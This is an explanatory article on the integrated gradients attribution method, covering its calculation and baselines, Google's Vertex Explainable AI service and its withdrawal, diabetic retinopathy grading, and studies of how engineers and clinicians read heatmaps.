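# Integrated gradients in deployed products and in clinical studies of heatmap aids

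## How integrated gradients makes a heatmap, and how diabetic retinopathy is graded

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It gives each input, such as a pixel of a photograph or a word of a sentence, a number called an attribution, which measures how much that input raised or lowered the output. Attributions drawn over an image make a heatmap. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It is a post-hoc method, meaning that it explains a network that has already been trained, without changing it. Google and others have since put it into software products. One of the inventors' first examples was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes causes, from photographs of the retina. Much of the evidence on whether such heatmaps help the people who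 read them comes from the same disease.

### The calculation

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. To explain a linear model, practitioners multiply each coefficient by its input value, and gradients are the closest equivalent to coefficients in a neural network. But a network's output often levels off once the evidence for an answer is strong enough. The gradient is then zero, so the inputs that produced the answer get no credit.

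Sundararajan and colleagues get round this by starting somewhere else. They choose a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, and move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, collecting gradients on the way. The attribution of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the way travelled. In words: take the average gradient along the line and multiply it by the distance that this input moved.

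The attributions then have a property called completeness. They sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The function F = min(1, x₁ + x₂), which adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1, illustrates all of this. At the input (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 2, so small changes to x₁ or x₂ don't change the output, and both gradients are 0. A map of plain gradients would be blank, although the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input.

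At fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, the point is (1.5α, 0.5α) and the sum is 2α. The gradient for each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5, when the sum hits the cap, and 0 after that, so its average over the whole line is 0.5. Multiplying this average by each input's distance from the baseline gives 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for x₁ and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for x₂, which sum to 1, as completeness requires. The 0.25 is x₂'s share of the credit, not the amount the output would fall without x₂, since F(1.5, 0) is still 1.

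The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), where the output is already 1, both attributions are 0 because the output does not change. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore advise a baseline where the network's score is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly the score. For images, they use an all-black picture. With this baseline, a black pixel always gets zero attribution, however the network uses it, because the formula multiplies by distance from the baseline.

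Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. With five points in the example, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the attributions are 0.6 and 0.2. These sum to 0.8, but completeness requires 1. The missing 0.2 is numerical error, which anyone can detect without knowing the true attributions. With 25 points, the attributions are 0.72 and 0.24, and the gap shrinks to 0.04. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were generally enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend that developers check the sum and add steps if it is off.

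The completeness check fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the inputs. For min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They defended the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer other sets of axioms that do single the method out. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a different path. Any path from the baseline to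 the input satisfies completeness, so two heatmaps of the same prediction can both pass the check and mark different pixels.

### From pixel scores to an overlay

A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, so integrated gradients produces three scores per pixel. In their retinal example, Sundararajan and colleagues add the three scores for each pixel and overlay the totals on a grey version of the photograph, with green for positive and red for negative. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) describes red for positive and blue for negative as typical, so red has opposite meanings in the two schemes.

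The sign of a pixel's score can also be misread. With a black baseline, no pixel can be darker than its starting point, so the sign comes entirely from the averaged gradient. A negative score means that brightening the pixel would, on average, have lowered the network's score. In the 2017 example, the insides of the lesions came out negative and the rims positive, which Sundararajan and colleagues took to mean that the network relies on the lesion's boundary. For dark lesions, another possible reading is that the darkness itself raises the disease score. The inside of the lesion would then get a negative score, which a doctor could mistake for evidence against disease.

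A heatmap describes the model, and only indirectly the eye. Completeness ties the scores only to the network's output, so the scores add up just as well when the grade is wrong. If a speck of dust on the lens leads a network to call an eye diseased, a faithful map marks the dust. An odd-looking map is hard to interpret because the fault may lie in the network or in the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that separated the two, so they argued from axioms instead. Asking doctors which maps look right doesn't settle it either. Singh and colleagues want expert ratings to play a part, but they warn that such ratings can favour methods that match the expert's expectations over methods that reflect the network. The network may also use different criteria from the doctor's. Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Interpreting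 Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* that it had not been investigated whether grading networks follow the same scale as human specialists.

Two other heatmap methods recur in the clinical literature. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map (14 by 14 cells in some networks) of the regions that raise the score for one class. Guided backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), passes a signal backwards from the output to the pixels and discards its negative parts at each step. The resulting pictures are sharp but are not true gradients.

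### Diabetic retinopathy and its lesions

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Patients may have no vision loss even when the disease is advanced, according to Merck Manuals' *Diabetic Retinopathy*, so health services photograph the retinas of people who still see well.

The earliest sign is the microaneurysm, a small red dot where the wall of a capillary bulges outward. Haemorrhages are bleeds within the retina, shaped like dots, blots or flames. CU Anschutz's *discussion and pictures of diabetic retinopathy lesions* explains that they are usually larger than microaneurysms and have uneven edges, but eMedicine's *Diabetic Retinopathy* adds that small ones look much the same as microaneurysms. Hard exudates are yellow deposits left by leaking vessels, and cotton-wool spots are fuzzy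 white patches where the nerve layer has lost its blood supply. Later the veins look beaded and abnormal small vessels appear within the retina. In the last stage new vessels grow on the optic disc or elsewhere, and can bleed into the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye. *Preventing sight loss from proliferative diabetic retinopathy* (2015) describes obvious new vessels as a clear case for laser treatment.

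Lesion size matters for any heatmap. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, estimate that a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less of a 299-by-299 image and about seven pixels of a 779-by-779 image. One cell of a 14-by-14 grid laid over the larger image would cover about 3,100 pixels.

Macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, can occur at any stage of DR and is the most common cause of sight loss from DR. A flat photograph cannot show the retina's thickness, so graders treat hard exudates near the centre as a sign of oedema.

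### The five-level scale and referral

The International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale sorts these signs into five grades. It condenses a 14-level research scale, which *The Central Role of Oxidative Stress in Diabetic Retinopathy* describes as the gold standard but too complex for wide use. The definitions below follow Cleland (2023), *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*. The last column gives a Singapore programme's practice, from *Extending the diabetic retinopathy screening intervals in Singapore*.

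| Grade | Signs in the retina | Next step in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| None | No signs of DR | Photograph again in a year |
| Mild | Microaneurysms only | Photograph again in a year |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms (haemorrhages, hard exudates, cotton-wool spots) but less than severe | Eye centre within three months |
| Severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in all four quadrants, or beaded veins in two, or prominent abnormal small vessels in one | Eye centre, between one week and three months |
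| Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into or beneath the vitreous | Eye centre within one week |

Referable DR means moderate or worse, so the line between mild and moderate matters more to the patient than any other. Under Cleland's definitions, a single blot haemorrhage moves an eye from mild to moderate. In a programme like Singapore's, the patient then gets a specialist appointment instead of a yearly photograph. The Scottish protocol leaves the same eye in its lowest grade of disease. An Oslo study, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, uses the international scale but counts dot haemorrhages as mild. Some researchers also count macular oedema as referable disease, while *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* leaves it out because its photographs could not reliably show it.

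### Reference standards and disagreement

Researchers judge a grader or a network against a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. For DR, that standard is itself a human reading of the photograph. Krause and colleagues describe the usual ways of getting one: take the majority vote of three or more independent graders, have a senior grader settle disputes between two others, or have a panel discuss every disagreement until all its members agree. Some studies use fewer graders, and *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* relied on one experienced ophthalmologist.

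This choice affects how many diseased eyes are identified. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs separately, then resolve their disagreements through discussion. Each specialist working alone had caught between 74% and 82% of the eyes that the final consensus graded as having moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote caught 88%, and the other 12% were identified only through discussion.

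Earlier studies of agreement between graders report kappa values of 0.40 to 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Krause and colleagues also compared the majority grade of three ophthalmologists with the specialists' consensus, and a specialist reviewed all 193 disagreements to find their causes. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36%, artifacts such as dust or lens marks for 20%, and confusion between a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage for 16%. That confusion alone can change a grade between mild and moderate. Parts of the scale were also vague, so the specialists had to agree on finer definitions before they could agree on grades. They said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than is usual in everyday practice.

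Grading is also less consistent in everyday practice. In Singapore, *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography* attributes the variation among its graders partly to differences in expertise and a lack of standardised training. Graders differ even on whether a photograph is good enough to grade. Rejection rates ranged from 3% to 27% among the readers in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*.

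### Sensitivity, specificity and the reader study

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a grader calls diseased. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a grader calls healthy, where "healthy" in DR screening usually means below the referral line. In Krause and colleagues' data, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse DR by consensus, and the ophthalmologists identified 176 of them by majority vote, a sensitivity of 83.8%. They judged 1,569 of the other 1,600 photographs to be below that level, a specificity of 98.1%.

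Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. A network produces a confidence between 0 and 1, and its developers choose the threshold above which an eye counts as diseased. Krause and colleagues set theirs low, to miss as little disease as possible. Their network reached a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 92.3%. It missed 6 referable eyes while the ophthalmologists missed 34, but it raised 123 false alarms while they raised 31. A doctor who follows such a network closely will probably also miss fewer referable eyes and raise more false alarms. Human graders in the field can show the opposite pattern, with high specificity and low sensitivity. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* found that regional graders in a Thai national programme had a specificity of 98.0% and a sensitivity of 73.4%, with individual graders' sensitivity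 ranging from 41% to 91%.

In a reader study, clinicians judge the same kind of images under different forms of assistance, and researchers score their answers against a reference standard. In Google's 2019 study, ophthalmologists worked without help, with the network's grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. The heatmap's effect is the difference between the last two conditions, since comparing unaided doctors with those who had both would also include the effect of the grades.

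## Product documentation: which cloud services and libraries offer integrated gradients

A programmer can compute integrated gradients with a short piece of code, because the method needs only the network's outputs and gradients. Google also offers it as a cloud service, where customers register a model and request attributions along with its predictions. Google's instructions and warnings to these customers show who it expected to use attributions, and for what. Google is withdrawing the service, which will stop working on 16 March 2027.

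### From AI Explanations to Vertex Explainable AI

Google Cloud announced the service on 21 November 2019 under the name AI Explanations. *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* (Frey, 2019) presented it as a way to measure how much each item of data contributed to a model's output. Customers could use the results to improve their models or share them with the people who relied on those models. Frey, who directed product strategy for Google's cloud AI, argued that decision makers in some industries could not benefit from AI unless they could interpret it. *Google Cloud tackles adoption roadblocks with AI explainability toolkit* (Smolaks, 2019) named human resources and law enforcement as fields where the lack of explanations had held AI back. Frey's announcement does not mention medicine. The four customers it quotes are the broadcaster Sky, the home-security company Vivint,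 the food-technology company Wellio and the robot maker iRobot.

TechTarget described AI Explanations as a beta product inside AI Platform Prediction, Google's service for hosting customers' models. It also worked with AutoML Tables, which built models automatically from tables of data. Google shut down AutoML Tables in July 2024 and AI Platform Prediction in April 2025, and directed their customers to a newer platform, Vertex AI. The explanation feature there is called Vertex Explainable AI.

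### From a registered model to an overlay

For customers who bring their own model, the procedure that Google Cloud sets out comes down to six steps.

1. Register the model by importing it into Vertex AI. Customers of BigQuery ML, which trains models inside Google's data warehouse, can switch on automatic registration.
2. Choose an attribution method: sampled Shapley, integrated gradients or XRAI.
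3. Set how much computing to spend on each explanation. For integrated gradients and XRAI, this is the number of steps between the baseline and the input, from 1 to 100, and Google suggests 50 to anyone unsure.
4. Set a baseline, or accept the default of all zeros, which for an image is solid black.
5. For images, choose the type of overlay and its colours.
6. Send an image or a row of a table and request an explanation, one item at a time or in batches.

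The service then returns the model's prediction with the attributions. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* gives the example of a network that predicts how long a bike ride will last from the weather and past rides. A prediction request returns only a number of minutes, while an explanation request also returns a score for each feature, with the median ride as the baseline. For an image classifier, the customer gets the predicted class and an overlay that marks the pixels or areas that contributed most.

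The default baseline of zero may not suit tabular data. In a temperature column, for example, zero means a cold day rather than no temperature. A customer who keeps the default would therefore compare each ride with one on a freezing day, with every other column also set to zero. Google advises customers to choose a baseline that makes sense for their model.

The available methods also depend on how the customer built the model. Google offers all three methods for models that run in its ready-made containers for TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework. Models built with scikit-learn or XGBoost, two common tools for tabular data, get only sampled Shapley, as do models in a container that the customer made. Google's instructions for those models cover tables but not images, so a team with an image network outside the TensorFlow containers would have to compute its heatmaps some other way.

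### How the three methods differ

Sampled Shapley is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the result of a game among its players, which here are the features. The service starts with the features at their baseline values, switches them to their real values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. It repeats this for several random orders and averages the credits.

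The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) from the previous section shows how this works. At the input (1.5, 0.5), if x₁ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ is added first, it raises the output to 0.5 and x₁ adds the other 0.5. The averages over the two orders are 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, the same values that integrated gradients gives.

The two methods don't always agree. Google Cloud specifies that its integrated gradients method computes Aumann-Shapley values, a variant in which all the features increase together in tiny amounts instead of being added whole, one at a time. This difference caused the disagreement over min(x₁, x₂) in the previous section, and using more steps or more orders would not remove it. Google's description of its methods as approximations of "the Shapley value" hides this difference.

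XRAI builds on integrated gradients. It computes pixel scores twice, once from a black baseline and once from a white one, and separately divides the image into small regions of similar appearance. It then ranks the regions by attribution density, so the customer sees highlighted areas rather than scattered pixels.

Much of Google's advice on which method to use follows from how much computation each one needs. Sampled Shapley reruns the model each time it switches a feature. Treating every pixel of a 779-by-779 photograph as a feature would take about 607,000 runs for one ordering of the pixels, and about 15 million for the 25 orderings Google suggests. Integrated gradients needs about 50 gradient calculations at the suggested setting, because each one produces the gradients for all the pixels.

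| Method | What gets a score | Google's suggested setting | Where Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley | Each feature | 25 orders | Models without usable gradients, such as mixtures of decision trees and networks |
| Integrated gradients | Each pixel or feature | 50 steps | Neural networks with many inputs; low-contrast images such as X-rays |
| XRAI | Regions of an image | 50 steps | Ordinary photographs with several objects in them |

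### Steps, errors and baselines

Google Cloud tells developers who use XRAI to start at 50 steps and add more until the "sum to diff" property, another name for completeness, holds within their error tolerance.

The limit of 100 steps could be too low for some networks. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 100 and 1,000 steps for their translation network. However, their advice assumed evenly spaced points, while Google uses Gaussian quadrature, which spaces and weights the points unevenly and needs fewer of them to be accurate on a smooth curve. Some networks will probably still fail the check at 100 steps, and customers can't use more.

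The same check is useless for sampled Shapley, because the credits in any single order always add up to the whole change in output. Each feature's credit is measured from the output reached after the previous feature was added. With one order, the service would give the example above either (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), which are both wrong even though they sum to 1. The better test is to raise the number of orders and see whether the scores change. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions "could change dramatically" when a customer increases the precision of any of the methods.

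Changing the baseline can alter the attributions just as much. Google's overview says the service multiplies the averaged gradients by the original input, which matches the definition of integrated gradients only when the baseline is zero.

Google suggests two baselines for images, one black and one white, because pixels close to the baseline colour get a small multiplier. In a retinal photograph, a black baseline gives a small multiplier to dark haemorrhages, while a white baseline gives one to pale deposits such as hard exudates. A customer who used only the default black baseline would therefore favour pale lesions over dark ones, even before the network's own behaviour is taken into account.

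For XRAI, Google also offers a blurred copy of the photograph as the starting point, or baseline. A small dark spot disappears in the blur, so it differs from the baseline and can receive credit. Another option, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages their gradients, which can make a speckled map cleaner. A doctor who sees only the finished overlay cannot tell which of these options the developer chose.

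### Google's advice on medical images

Google's documentation comes closest to a clinical use of integrated gradients when it recommends the method for X-rays. The recommendation is based on contrast. Integrated gradients scores each pixel separately and, according to Google, highlights important areas regardless of their contrast. XRAI has to find regions first, so it works poorly when the whole image is one shade. It also does badly on very tall or wide images and slows down on very large ones.

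Google states this as advice and gives no accuracy figures for either method on medical images. Its pages don't cover retinal photographs. These have more colour than X-rays, but their smallest lesions are a problem for any region-based method, because a region that contains a microaneurysm will probably contain a good deal of healthy retina too. Pixel scores therefore look like the better choice, provided that the network has detected the lesion.

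Google admits, though, that pixel scores are harder to read. By default, the service outlines areas with high positive attributions. The outlines aren't ranked, so a reader can't tell which area mattered most, and one outline may run across several objects. The default also leaves out negative attributions. In the 2017 retinal example, such a map would mark only the rims of the lesions.

### What Google warns customers about

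The main benefits Google lists are for model builders. Attributions can help them find data problems that ordinary accuracy tests would miss, and they can make the model more efficient by removing features that contribute little. Google also warns that attributions do not always show whether a fault lies in the model or in its training data, and that attackers can manipulate attributions much as they can manipulate predictions.

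Each set of attributions explains one prediction, so Google advises developers who want to know how a model behaves in general to combine attributions over the whole dataset. This is straightforward for a table, where a column means the same thing in every row, but much harder for photographs, where the same pixel position may fall on a blood vessel in one eye and healthy tissue in the next. To check whether a retinal network relies on dust on the lens, someone would have to look through many heatmaps or sort the marked areas by type before combining them.

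Google also warns that attributions show only which patterns the model uses, and that a strong score for a feature does not mean the feature is really related to the outcome. Attributions alone cannot establish that a model is fair, unbiased or "of sound quality", and Google tells customers to check the training data and the usual performance measures too. Frey gave a shorter version of this warning at the launch.

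A heatmap that looks sensible to a doctor does not guarantee that the network's grade is correct. The network may put its highest scores on a haemorrhage and still grade an eye with moderate disease as severe.

### The withdrawal and the alternatives

Google deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026. The service still works but gets no new features, and its programming interfaces will close a year after the deprecation. Google gives no reason in its deprecation schedule or in the release note, which Releasebot's *Vertex AI Updates & Release Notes* reproduces.

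Google reorganised its AI products in the same year. ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* reported that a new product, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, takes over the features of Vertex AI. Google has also stopped updating the Vertex AI documentation, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI 中的生成式 AI 淘汰*, a Chinese-language list of discontinued features. The notice of the service's withdrawal doesn't mention the reorganisation, low demand or any doubt about the method, so the withdrawal is not evidence against integrated gradients.

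Google suggests two open-source tools as replacements for Vertex Explainable AI, whereas for most other items on its schedule it names another Google product. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) estimates Shapley values for individual predictions, with different algorithms for different kinds of model. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes altered copies of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

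Customers with tabular data should find the move fairly easy, since SHAP estimates the same kind of quantity as sampled Shapley. The move is harder with images. *Deep Model Explainability* describes TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, as the standard choice for many tabular models, but describes Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, as needing too much computation for inputs with hundreds of thousands of pixels. The usual solution is to score patches instead of pixels. Google's *Why you need to explain machine learning models* describes both LIME and Kernel SHAP as breaking an image into patches, but a patch, like an XRAI region, can be too large to single out a small lesion.

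Customers can still get pixel scores without Google's service. Packt's *Trusting and understanding integrated gradients* reports that two open-source libraries, shap and Captum, include the method. The shap library accompanies SHAP, one of Google's two suggestions, so customers who follow that suggestion can still use integrated gradients. Captum is a library for PyTorch, TensorFlow's main rival, so it also serves teams whose models fell outside Google's ready-made containers. With either library, developers run the calculation on their own machines and no longer depend on a supplier keeping the service open, but they have to choose the baseline and build any display a doctor would see.

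Google has a separate explanation feature in BigQuery, which Google Cloud promoted as producing millions of explanations within seconds from a single database query. At that scale, it is plainly meant for analysts with large tables rather than a clinician with one photograph. The withdrawal schedule covers only Vertex AI, not the BigQuery feature.

Some companies have built integrated gradients into their own systems. Uber says it uses the method in Michelangelo, its internal machine-learning platform, and calls integrated gradients "a compelling choice" for its theoretical strengths and practical convenience.

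### Evidence of use and benefit

None of this shows how many people used the attributions. Frey's figure of "tens of thousands of businesses" covers all customers of Google's cloud AI, and most of them may never have requested an explanation. The four customers she quotes were praising a product that launched that day. Sky and iRobot were "excited" about the progress, and Vivint's chief data scientist expected it to improve his team's skills. None of the four reported that attributions had helped them find a fault or improve a decision.

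Google justified the BigQuery feature by citing a PwC survey in which 82% of chief executives believed that people would need explanations before they could trust AI-based decisions. This finding gives companies a reason to sell explanations, but it isn't evidence that explanations lead people to trust correct predictions more and wrong ones less.

The attribution examples in Google's overview are bike rides, cats, dogs and flowers, and Google's sample programs for integrated gradients classify images and predict house prices. The overview does describe a doctor using explanations, but they come from a different feature, which retrieves the training examples most similar to a new case. A model decides whether a patient has a cold or the flu. If it chooses flu and all the similar patients also had flu, Google suggests that the doctor can be more confident in the answer "without having to take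 a closer look". If the similar patients had a mixture of diagnoses, it suggests getting a doctor's opinion. Google offers this as a way to decide which cases most need a human label, so that experts spend their time on the difficult ones.

The similar patients are not an independent second opinion, because the service finds them by comparing the network's internal representations of the cases, usually from the layer just before the output. If the network wrongly places a patient among the flu cases based on her symptoms, her nearest neighbours will also be flu cases. The explanation would then reinforce the mistake, and the doctor would have skipped the examination that could have caught it.

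## Interviews and ratings: what engineers and clinicians say about attributions

Researchers have questioned people who used attributions daily, most of them engineers and data scientists. Two other studies asked medical staff what they thought of heatmaps, but neither is known to have used integrated gradients.

### Who reads attributions inside organisations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Ankur Taly, one of the inventors of integrated gradients, was on the research team. About 20 of the interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanations. Most struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs and hoped explanations would help. Some also wanted to satisfy auditors or answer customers' complaints.

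The other 30 or so worked at organisations that mostly belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. Attribution was the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common attribution method. The usual readers were engineers, who checked before launch whether the model relied on sensible features. People affected by the model's decisions rarely saw an explanation, partly because attributions often clashed with what subject experts believed. Sometimes this happened because the model had learned a coincidental pattern. Some organisations had experts vet the explanations before users saw them.

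One company, called only Organisation A in the study, helped financial institutions find malicious reviews and used integrated gradients to show a hired moderator which word contributed most to a review being flagged. This is the closest case in the interviews to a doctor using a heatmap, because the moderator sees the attributions while deciding each case. The study lists completeness as the test for these explanations and for those shown to loan officers and insurance risk analysts. Completeness concerns only the arithmetic of the scores, so it cannot show whether the moderators caught more malicious reviews or removed fewer honest ones.

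Organisation B analysed video of drivers' faces with heatmaps from variants of gradient methods. Its model for detecting raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling. Heatmaps are well suited to exposing this kind of fault, but the engineers could only look at them one video at a time, and they had about 100 million frames. Google's documentation advises developers to combine attributions over a whole dataset, but Organisation B's head of AI thought that an average of many heatmaps contained little information.

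### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one attribution method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed, meaning that they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Almost nobody compared the raw scores, because each method has its own scale. The researchers recruited through mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so the figures describe people with a special interest in the subject, not data scientists in general.

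One interviewee described a loan refusal that two methods explained differently. In one explanation, a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other it counted in favour of approval. The interviewee would trust the same prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on models for tables, news articles and photographs. On the table models, integrated gradients agreed closely with gradient times input but consistently disagreed with plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

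Two attribution methods can rank the same inputs differently and both be right. Take F = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5). The gradients are 2 and 1, so a gradient method ranks x₁ first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero here multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, which gives 2 and 5, so it ranks x₂ first. The first ranking shows which input would move the output more if it changed slightly, while the second shows which input accounts for more of the output's rise from the baseline. A reader who sees only a list of "important features" can't tell which ranking it is.

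The gap was widest on photographs. The researchers ranked every pixel in each of 1,449 images. The correlation between the integrated gradients and SmoothGrad rankings was 0.001, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They used 400 steps for integrated gradients, more than its inventors usually needed, so numerical error probably didn't cause the disagreement.

That figure may overstate how different the two maps would look to a person. Pixel scores often flip between positive and negative over a short distance, so two maps could mark the same part of a photograph and still rank its pixels in unrelated orders. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole segments of each photograph, had a correlation of 0.90. This doesn't show that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad would agree on regions, because LIME and Kernel SHAP are different methods and ranking a few segments is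 much easier than ranking thousands of pixels.

Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing pairs of them to 25 participants, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews. The explanations were for a network that predicted whether COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, would rate a defendant as high or low risk. When participants thought that two explanations disagreed, they could pick one or answer "it depends". They chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time.

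Participants' reasons for preferring one explanation over another had little to do with the network. In 33% of cases they cited a method's theory or how recent it was, in 32% they said that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data. One participant called integrated gradients "more rigorous" than SmoothGrad because of its paper and axioms. The axioms set the method apart, but they don't establish that its ranking is more useful for judging a defendant's risk score.

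Fourteen participants said they had encountered disagreements between explanations in their everyday work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. The study's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners use rules of thumb or are unsure, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

Later, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tried to reduce disagreement by making agreement between explanation methods part of a network's training. Practitioners then have fewer conflicts to settle, but two methods can agree and both mislead. Measuring faithfulness, as two of the participants suggested, looks more promising, but there are many ways to do it, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that these measures also conflict on tabular data. A data scientist who wants a principled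 choice of method therefore has to choose a measure first.

### Surveys since 2025

The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues and by Krishna and colleagues describe practice several years ago. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of later research, reports that practitioners have brought explanation toolkits into their daily work since 2023 and that they adapt SHAP and LIME output to show the features that matter most to a particular audience. This suggests that explanations now reach people other than the engineers who built the model. Adapting the output also means that someone has decided which scores those people see.

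*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, includes a survey in which 70.6% of respondents used attribution methods, and they named 16 different ones. Of all respondents, 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 38.2% had no means of fitting explanations into their work. These percentages fit a sample of 34 people or a multiple of 34, so the survey may have been small. The researchers warn that people who find explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

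*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 language-processing specialists from industry and academia. They mostly used gradient methods and methods that alter the input and observe the output. Only four said their methods met their goals.

### Technicians and electrocardiograms

The medical study with the most favourable answers took place at Portal Telemedicina, a Brazilian company that provides remote diagnosis. About 7.5% of the company's medical exams are of poor quality, and doctors often discover the problem only after the patient has gone home, which can mean a second long journey to the clinic. The company built a network to flag bad electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, while the patient was still at the clinic. Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality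 Electrocardiograms*, asked nine of the company's staff what kind of explanation should come with the flag.

The nine were two executives, three developers and four technicians who perform the exams. In interviews of about an hour, each saw a poor recording and three kinds of explanation:

- a heatmap, with the most important part of the recording in red
- the same recording with the faulty part replaced by a normal one
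- a page of facts about the network, such as its training data and intended use

All nine found the heatmap useful, and almost all thought it the best choice for technicians. They liked its simplicity, and one said "the less information, the better". Most thought the page of facts would suit executives or doctors, and nobody thought it would help a technician during an exam.

Lucic and colleagues do not name the attribution method behind the heatmap. They planned to use Grad-CAM in the clinics because it was easy to add to the company's software. The interviews therefore support heatmaps as a type of display, not any particular way of computing them.

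The staff were also reacting to a single prepared example, and the working system might have produced less convincing maps. On a test set with a realistic share of bad recordings, the network caught 42% of them, and 68% of its flags were correct. Out of 1,000 recordings with 75 bad ones, it would catch about 32, miss about 43 and wrongly flag about 15. A heatmap can't help with the 43 missed recordings, because without a flag the technician has no reason to look at the heatmap. For the 15 false alarms, a persuasive heatmap could convince a technician to repeat a good exam.

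Several participants worried about this kind of deference. One said some doctors already believed the AI would do the work better than they could, so they left it to the AI.

### Radiologists and muscle scans

Seven radiologists who judged heatmaps of muscle scans were much more critical. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, built a network to detect distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases, in magnetic resonance images. It classified about 95% of images correctly. The radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, assessed five of its heatmaps, which the team had deliberately chosen to vary in quality.

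Most radiologists saw limited diagnostic value in the maps, though a few comments were favourable, such as "fairly useful". They complained that the red areas spread beyond the muscle or missed part of the disease, and one called a map "very broad and generic". Nobody agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five of the seven radiologists said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

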